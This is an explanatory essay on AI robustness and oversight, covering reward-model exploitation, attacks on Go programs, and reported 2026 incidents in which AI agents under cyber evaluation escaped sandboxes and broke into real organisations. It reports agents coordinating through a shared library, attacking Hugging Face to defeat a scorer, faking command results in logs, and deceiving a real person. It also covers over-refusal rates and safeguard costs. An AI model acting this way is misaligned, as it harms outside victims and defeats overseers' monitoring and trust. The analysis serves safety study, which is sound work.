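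A commenter doubted that it generally matters whether the system can discover a false assumption. A nuclear reactor built on bad assumptions can do harm without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice that an assumption was false and do nothing about it. Preferring a less capable system also doesn't imply that we face an adversary, just as the driver of a lorry with bad brakes would prefer a weaker engine without the engine being her opponent.

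The argument works only if what the system learns also pushes its behaviour in a harmful direction. This happens in the programming example because the reward favours hidden holes. In other cases a better learner may be safer. For instance, if a few training examples are mislabelled by accident, it may recognise the mistakes and work out what the developers meant.

### Training against an imperfect judge

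Much of modern training relies on automated scoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives a high score to some kind of bad answer, training will favour that kind of answer.

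FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this comparison to most plans for aligning advanced AI. In these plans, a main system acts in the world, and helper systems train or check it. The plan fails if the main system exploits a helper. The essay gives subjective ratings of this danger, based on how capable the main system would be of exploiting a helper and how strongly training or its own aims would push it to do so.

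| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| Provides behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, which the main system then imitates | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

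The first row carries the most risk because exploiting the helper directly raises the score. In the last row, the score doesn't depend on the helper, but some pressure to exploit it remains if developers use the helper's verdicts to decide which training runs to continue.

The argument also requires that helpers have weaknesses to exploit. According to FAR.AI, as of 2023 no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had withstood a well-resourced attack. Robust systems were also less accurate. DensePure, a leading method for resisting small changes to images, was 84 per cent accurate on unaltered pictures, a level that ordinary systems had reached four years earlier. The universal jailbreaks that Davies's team later found support the claim about vulnerability, but they took increasingly long to find, which suggests that developers can at least slow attackers down.

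The essay gives a 20 per cent chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they will do so afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Because the essay expects slow progress, it favours alignment methods that would still work if the helpers had flaws.

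### The Go programs that lost

Even a highly skilled system can have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Go programs are a good test of this because they play better than any human and are meant to beat opponents who are trying to exploit them. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games, though training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack also worked on two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat, but the researchers could still exploit it when it examined 10 million positions before a move, far more than it needs to outplay humans.

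Later repairs did not remove the weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training on the positions that had caused trouble, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original, which leads the program to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones.

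These results are strong evidence that superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence that ordinary training will find a judge's flaws. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent trying to win, yet this did not expose the weakness. A separate attacker, trained against an unchanging copy of KataGo, exposed it. A reward model is in a similar position to that copy if it stays unchanged while another model trains against it, but not if people keep correcting it.

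### Correcting the judge in time

A critic of FAR.AI's argument emphasised this difference. Developers can keep asking people to rate the model's latest answers and update the reward model accordingly. The reward model then only has to be right about the answers the model currently gives and others close to them. Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how strongly it can optimise against the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that people must supply more ratings.

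An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives top marks to one kind of bad answer. At first, the model being trained produces this kind once in a million answers, and each round of training doubles the odds. The last column shows the chance that people who check 1,000 random answers will see at least one bad one.

| Rounds of training | Share of bad answers | Chance that reviewers see one |
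|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 15 | 3.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 51% | Over 99.9% |

If people check after 15 rounds, they will almost certainly discover the problem while it affects only about 3 per cent of answers. But if each round multiplied the odds by a thousand, the affected share would reach 50 per cent after two rounds, and a check after 15 would come far too late. Frequent feedback therefore works if exploitation spreads slowly compared with the checks and reviewers can recognise a bad answer.

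A defender of FAR.AI's argument doubted that people could correct the reward model's flaws quickly enough. The defender said that models that outperform humans may need much longer training, and that if people had to correct nearly every flaw individually, the reward model would save them little work. The defender also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a part of the model, and that later training would teach that part to hide better instead of removing it. The critic replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback was already a commercial success, that larger models seemed to need fewer ratings, and that a model exploiting its reward model would usually just be less useful, which would give developers a financial reason to fix it.

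The defender suggested an experiment that could narrow this disagreement. Developers would train a model against the current judge, collect human ratings of the result, and use them to improve the judge. They would then reset the model to its earlier state and retrain it with the improved judge, so that the final version retained nothing it had learned from the faulty one. The extra resources this required, compared with ordinary training, would indicate how much the judge's fragility matters. However, the experiment would measure only the errors that people can recognise.

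In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), host Daniel Filan imagines Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and rewarding it for decisions that will increase long-run profit, when no one is sure which decisions those are. Ziegler replies that people could evaluate many hard-to-judge tasks like this fairly well if they could look years ahead and nothing were optimising against their evaluation. Neither condition holds in the cases that worry him. Rating the robot more often would not help Amazon if its directors kept approving the same bad decision because it looked good.

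### Which properties have to withstand an adversary?

Filan's example suggests that the answer depends on whether anything seeks out or selects for a system's failures. A public chatbot's refusals have to withstand attack because some users will try to get around them. A reward model has to resist exploitation by the model it is training. A monitor has to be similarly robust if the system it watches may be hostile. But if an assistant sometimes writes clumsy prose and nothing selects for clumsiness, its average performance is what matters.

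This still leaves the problem of how to achieve robustness where it is needed. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI alignment, discussed it online. Dai hoped that controlling AI would not require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano would be satisfied with a system that withstood adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A much smarter adversary could probably compromise the system some other way, just as a burglar can steal a computer without knowing its password.

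Dai did not see how this limit made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its weaknesses before the adversary does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", and nobody has one. Searching for weaknesses fails against an adversary even slightly smarter than the searchers. A red team of AI systems might do better, but another AI with different abilities could find kinds of weakness the red team missed. Red-teamers also need a human to tell them what counts as a catastrophe, and the human might not recognise every one.

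Christiano hoped to make harmful inputs steadily harder to find, though he did not claim to have a solution. He compared this with methods that make a system more reliable on a given input. For example, if a system answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three such votes is right about 99.8 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help with an input that makes the system fail every time. For those inputs, Christiano wanted a procedure that repeatedly shrinks the set of failures until an adversary with limited resources can't find one. He acknowledged that it would not fix weaknesses introduced by the learning process itself.

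Dai's objection refutes the claim that a red team can find every weakness. It has less force against Christiano's aim of making the search too difficult to carry out. That aim has precedents in cryptography, where people have mathematical reasons to believe that the search is hard.

### Carlsmith's intermediate view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing when he was about to join Anthropic, accepts much of the pessimists' description of AI but not their conclusion. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training will fill an AI with strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. Carlsmith finds this plausible. He also accepts that if an AI optimised the long-term future extremely hard, even small errors in its values could leave almost nothing that humans care about.

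But he doesn't think developers need to build such an AI. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to seize power. Its motives then only have to be good enough on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it such an opportunity. He compares this with a program that recognises cats. The program may use such strange criteria that it misclassifies an altered photograph, yet it may still classify nearly every photograph it is given correctly, including kinds that weren't in its training data.

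The comparison depends on the difference between classifying and maximising. Recognising a cat in an ordinary picture requires a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most catlike picture possible, because maximising involves searching for extreme cases. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to act dishonestly is more like recognising cats. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action conceivable.

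An AI that rules out plans it recognises as dishonest can still favour the dishonest ones it missed if it then picks the highest-scoring plan that remains. Suppose it considers 1,000 business plans, 100 of them dishonest, and has a 1 per cent chance of missing each dishonest plan. If it chooses at random from the plans that pass, it will act dishonestly about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the dishonest plans are also the most profitable and it always picks the most profitable plan that passes, it will act dishonestly whenever at least one dishonest plan passes, which is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent of the time. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". He thinks it is most serious when an AI has many ways to take over, so he also wants developers to restrict what the system can do.

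In his view, developers still have to rule out that a model is only pretending to be good in training, and make sure that real good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations the first time it matters. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls relying on such systems to refuse power "extremely dangerous" and wants any period of relying on them to be short.

### What evidence could settle

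Some of the disagreement is about how hard AI systems optimise. Pope notes that GPT models predict text without trying to make the world's text more predictable. Even when told they can influence their future training data, they don't simply choose the most predictable passages. This counts against the idea that training on a goal always creates a desire for that goal. But a critic in a related debate distinguished language models that only predict text from agents that search for high-scoring plans. Such agents may find plans that their scoring wrongly favours. Researchers can test this by giving an agent more planning time and measuring whether it exploits a known flaw in its scoring more often.

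Evidence could also show how often training produces misaligned models, though researchers would have to agree on what counts as evidence. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. Pope adds that computer security has clear signs of a break, such as a stolen file, while alignment research mostly lacks them. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AI that values signs of human happiness, such as smiles. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he says Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute it, because the objection depends on a disputed theory of what reinforcement learning produces.

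Even an experiment may not settle such an argument. One researcher constructed a case in which gradient descent created a self-reinforcing pattern that took over the search, as some pessimists had predicted. The case had only 16 parameters, far fewer than any real network. When someone else raised the number to 1,000, the results were very different and weakly suggested that such patterns become rarer in larger systems. People still disagreed about what this meant for real networks. Repeating the test on realistically sized networks with ordinary training would be more informative than either result.

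The two sides also differ on whether people could recover from a failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting low-stakes if no single action can be catastrophic. Developers can then aim for good average performance, because people can correct mistakes as they appear. In a high-stakes setting, developers have to prevent the worst failures, and the paper proposes adversarial training for this. In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Rohin Shah said one reason for optimism was that gradual progress would let people correct AI systems while they are in use and make early failures less likely to be fatal to humanity.

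Developers can rehearse some recoveries by planting a fault in a model and timing how long their staff take to notice it and shut the model down. They can't safely test whether humanity would recover from a system able to prevent its own correction, so they have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about how far evidence from weaker systems applies to more capable ones.

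## Have AI systems under test behaved like attackers?

In the summer of 2026, tests of hacking skill accidentally produced some of this evidence. Testers had told AI agents to break into practice targets, and some agents went on to attack real companies and people unconnected to the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed such cases within two weeks of one another.

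### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. The agents could install software only from an internal library, which OpenAI expected to be a safe substitute for the public internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do.

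All the agents shared the library, so some of them noticed one another's activity and began leaving messages there. Agents also found flaws in the library that let them reach the internet. The library therefore undermined the agents' isolation both from each other and from the outside, much as a single bug could expose all seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's password example.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, which gave them control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and access to private code and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on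 an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with other agents. Testing agents one at a time, and treating each as an independent trial, would have badly underestimated the risk.

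### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for evidence that they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

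The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for the answers. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to disguise how it got it.

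Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended, more than 22 per cent should have gone unsolved. Some of the recorded solutions may themselves have been cheats, which could explain the gap.

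The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so they did not simply misunderstand the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat. One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

Some agents ended their own runs early to send the others information about the scorer. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. But at least one of the agents that did this still had a large budget left, and an agent interested only in its own score would have had less reason to help. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain this behavior.

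### Deceiving the scorer and deceiving people

Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained command results that agents had faked. All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though the researchers could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the fakes in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use a different record.

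The agents nearly always targeted the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description. Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, which they showed little interest in disguising.

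This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates and had to agree to the seven questions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important removal. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

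The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models that had taken part. Its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to transcripts, so the figures for participation are fairly reliable, though the account of motives is less so.

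### What training had rewarded

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Its own evidence suggests that the underlying behaviors were not so rare. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the shared library since May, during training. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed parts of the system it was not supposed to touch.

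In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site with a particular time stamp. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it had more control over the computer than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward for this. Training here acted as the selection process without intent described earlier, because the reward favoured agents that look for extra powers even though nobody wanted such agents.

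OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the library as a message board during an ExploitGym run. They decided they didn't need to stop the run. After the agents' activity crashed the library on 4 July, staff rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new weaknesses, just as attackers can find new jailbreaks when a filter blocks only old ones.

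### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers believed that the test environments, provided by an outside company, were isolated and fictional, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest dated from April.

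The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic identified six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how restrained the models are, because the review covered every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and in many of those runs the model may never have come across a real company's systems.

A fault in the test explains more here than in OpenAI's case. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Models' habit of treating their surroundings as a test can thus put outsiders at risk, as well as distort estimates of what the models can do. But *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the models behaved differently from one another once there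 was evidence that the targets were real, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

### The UK institute's measurements

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

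Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so no barrier failed in this case. The mistake was to assume that the agents would keep to the targets they had been given. Some sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems, or left behind accounts that later agents could use. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to.

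The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. It also says the institute is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Models took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 per cent. The rate varied widely between models, and nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. If the institute had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have broken the rules in about half of its runs. Five models took no unsanctioned actions, but with 17 runs each, their true rates could still be up to 18 per cent by the rule of three.

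The institute counted unsanctioned actions even though the attempts failed. Completed attacks matter most to a possible victim, but counting attempts gives a fairer comparison of models' willingness to break the rules, because completing an attack also takes skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs. If one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them, counting only completed attacks would make the second look about five times as inclined to break the rules.

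### A goal, a faulty test or a disposition?

Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack stressed that the agents were only carrying out their assigned task. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the UK cases "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

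The concentration on unsolved tasks supports this reading, since agents mostly turned to the message board when they had no legitimate way to succeed. But the agents knew their assigned goal was to exploit a particular flaw, and they pursued a passing score instead. By August OpenAI itself was describing their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

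Faulty tests also contributed. Most of these attacks would not have happened without impossible tasks, a shared library and a mistaken internet connection. But these faults explain only how an agent could leave its assignment. In the UK exercise, seven models had internet access and only two misused it, so differences between the models must explain part of the result, whether in their dispositions, their skills or the number of runs each had.

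Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". One commenter there suggested a simpler explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful to a system trying very hard to finish a task. The two views are compatible. The evidence best fits a habit, strengthened by training, of getting around obstacles to a task even when the instructions forbid it. This habit is a disposition to exceed limits, but it requires no hostility towards people and no aim beyond the task. The agents fit the definition of an adversary to the scorer and to Hugging Face, but there is much less evidence that they were working against their human supervisors.

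Testers could check this by giving the same model only tasks it can solve, in the same flawed sandbox. If the attacks stopped, blocked tasks would be the trigger, and if they continued, the model would be disposed to attack even when it could solve its task.

### Systems told to hack, with safeguards off

The testers had asked the agents to attack a practice target, so only attacks on anything else were failures. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how often an assistant asked to sort invoices would break into a company. An agent's commitment to staying within its assignment may also be weaker when the assignment is itself an attack.

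The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. Nobody had mentioned hacking, but the agent tried to compromise the shared library to get the files. The attempt failed, but it followed the same pattern as the later attack.

The safeguards were switched off during the incidents, so the incidents are weak evidence of how the public products behave. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI's results are preliminary and come from a test it designed after the incidents.

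Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, the reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. A single agent started the main message board. Developers also run their most capable models without these safeguards during training and testing, so their own staff and others on the internet are exposed to the unprotected model.

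### How developers changed their tests

OpenAI removed the shared library from its research environment and restricted outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, with two independent layers of network control. It is also using its own models to search the environment for weaknesses. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single component, including through undiscovered flaws, so it is in effect treating the agent under test as a capable attacker, whatever its motives.

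OpenAI has extended automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluation runs. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when staff saw the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after learning what to look for. The monitors are also AI models, and they could fail by reading transcripts too leniently, as Sol did with those from July.

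Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls won't be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also adding reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour, and it has set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs of possible internet access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training, strengthened its security rules and made organisational changes.

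METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log every such incident and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst. The logs would be useful for estimating risk only if they also recorded how many runs passed without incident, what the agents had been told to do, and which safeguards were on.

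## How much pessimism is worth its cost?

OpenAI's new precautions delayed its work and increased its computing needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. The added monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20 per cent. The stricter rules also delayed research, probably including some safety research, since OpenAI prioritised moving that work to secured environments.

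Caution also burdens users, mostly when a safeguard mistakes them for attackers. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a filter stops all 100 but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. The filter then blocks about 50,000 legitimate requests a day.

```
legitimate requests           = 10,000,000 − 100     = 9,999,900
wrongly blocked               = 0.005 × 9,999,900    ≈ 50,000
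wrong blocks per attack       = 50,000 / 100         = 500
share of blocks that are right = 100 / 50,100        ≈ 0.2%
```

The filter allows 99.5 per cent of legitimate requests, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its blocks are mistakes. If it stopped only half the attacks, it would block 1,000 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped.

Whether 500 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much harm an attack would do. If each wrong block costs a user $1 in lost time, stopping one malicious request must prevent $500 of expected harm for the filter to break even. The figures in the next table are invented.

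| Result of a successful attack | Harm | Chance of success if not blocked | Expected harm per attack | Is the filter worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting poem | $1 | 100% | $1 | No |
| Fraudulent payment | $2,000 | 50% | $1,000 | Yes |
| The same payment, if the bank recovers 80% | $400 | 50% | $200 | No |
| Engineered epidemic | $1 trillion | 1 in a billion | $1,000 | Yes |
| The same epidemic, if success is less likely | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | $100 | No |

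A worst-case assumption about the same attack is harder to justify if the bank can reverse the payment. Nobody can reverse an epidemic, but whether the assumption is justified there depends on whether the chance of causing one is one in a billion or one in ten billion, and no test can distinguish those probabilities.

Reducing the number of mistakes may be more productive. Suppose a stronger model checks every request the filter flags, releases 90 per cent of the legitimate ones and still stops all the attacks. That leaves 50 wrong blocks per attack, and the filter breaks even at $50 of expected harm. Blocking requests for help with an epidemic is then worthwhile on either estimate. OpenAI uses this kind of check for GPT-5.6, pausing some high-risk answers until a more capable model has reviewed them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026).

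### How often do safeguards refuse harmless requests?

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show that wrongful refusals can be greatly reduced. After an overcautious first version, Sharma and colleagues built one that raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for their final system. On 10 million requests a day, the first figure would mean about 38,000 extra refusals and the second about 5,000 refusals in total. The number of wrongful refusals would be slightly lower, because some refusals would be correct.

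A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose 1 per cent of the 10 million requests concern biology, and these account for 4,000 of the 5,000 refusals. The filter then refuses 4 per cent of biology requests and about 0.01 per cent of the others. It would refuse a biologist's requests about 400 times as often as other users' requests, and the biologist might reasonably call the product unusable even though its developer reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent.

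Computer security has the same problem, because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. OpenAI tries to tell them apart by looking at patterns of use across accounts. It still warned that its safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests during the GPT-5.6 preview, though Help Net Security doesn't give a rate for such disruptions.

Researchers also test for wrongful refusals with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that a Llama 2 model with its standard safety instructions refused 38 per cent of 250 such prompts outright. The model is now old, and ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke mistakes. Such a test is better for showing why a model refuses than for estimating how often it does.

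### Worst credible accidents and likely ones

Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how much to spend on improbable disasters. The older of their two main methods is to specify a severe but credible accident and require operators to show that a plant would survive it. For American reactors, the classic case is a sudden, complete break in the cooling system's largest pipe. Emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if the plant has lost outside power and one safety component has failed. Engineers call these specified accidents the design basis.

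If a nuclear plant is required to survive a specified pipe break, nobody has to estimate how likely the break is, and inspectors can check whether the plant meets the requirement. But operators have little reason to prepare for accidents the requirement doesn't cover. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor's core melted, although the leak was much smaller than the one engineers had designed the plant to survive. The specified event can also be too mild. The Fukushima plant was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

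Probabilistic safety analysis instead traces many possible chains of failures and weights each by its likelihood. Four years before Three Mile Island, the US Reactor Safety Study used this method to show that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break did. The method's weakness is that its result can depend on a probability the analysts left out, as in this invented case of a plant with two emergency pumps.

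```
small leak in a given year                      1 in 1,000
failure of each pump when needed                1 in 100
leak and two independent pump failures:
  0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01                           = 1 in 10 million
add a 1-in-1,000 chance that one cause
  disables both pumps:
  0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.001)                      ≈ 1 in 900,000
```

The shared cause makes the accident 11 times as likely. At Fukushima, the tsunami was a shared cause that disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. Reviewers had warned in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its uncertainty.

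The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses probabilities to supplement its fixed requirements. For sabotage, it specifies the attackers that plants must defend against, since someone who wants a meltdown will disable both a pump and its backup on purpose. This "design-basis threat" includes armed attackers with help from inside the plant, but the rules expressly exempt operators from designing plants to withstand attacks by enemy governments.

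AI companies have moved between the same two methods. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed the controls required for each level of danger, but Anthropic came to find such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It now publishes a report every three to six months that estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. These reports can cover dangers that an old list would have missed, but outsiders will find them harder to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

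### The case for proportion

Payment companies accept some fraud because preventing all of it would cost more. Suppose a company handles $1 billion of payments a month and loses $1 million to fraud. A stricter check would halve the fraud, saving the company $500,000, but would wrongly decline 0.5 per cent of payments, worth $5 million. If shops lose those sales and would have made a 20 per cent profit on them, they lose $1 million, twice what the company saves.

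One critic of Yudkowsky's drone dialogue offered PayPal as a counterexample to its claim that security can't wait. PayPal's founders didn't foresee at first that they would have to deal with fraud, yet the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. PayPal could learn this way because its losses were many and small. The critic also noted that a start-up's early software mainly serves to find out what customers want, so heavy spending on security may protect a product that nobody will use.

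Schneier (2015) reprinted James Mickens's satire of elaborate threat models in *Mickens on Security*. Mickens, a computer scientist, divides all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. He says a good password and some care with emails will stop everyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. On this view, work on most of the attackers in research papers is wasted.

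Several of Schneier's readers objected that this ignored the cases in between. One pointed out that former intelligence staff can sell their techniques to criminals. Another cited the break-ins at Sony and the retailer Target, where a company's inadequate security harmed other people. A third argued that encryption still helps against a powerful agency, because it makes mass surveillance too expensive and forces the agency to choose its targets. Like the measures of effort described earlier, these replies justify defences that make attacks harder or more expensive, but not unlimited spending on defence against the strongest imaginable attacker.

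Security experts may also have an incentive to exaggerate. An expert who correctly dismisses a threat gets little credit, because the answer seems obvious afterward, while people soon forget her warnings about threats that never appear. She therefore protects her reputation best by listing everything that could go wrong and taking credit for whatever does, but readers of such a list can't tell which items deserve funding.

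Asking experts for probabilities would help, because scoring their forecasts penalizes indiscriminate alarm. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Suppose an expert lists 20 threats and two of them occur. If she gave every threat a 50 per cent chance, her score is 0.25, and if she gave each a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.09. But scoring works only for threats common enough to produce a record, and it can't distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion one.

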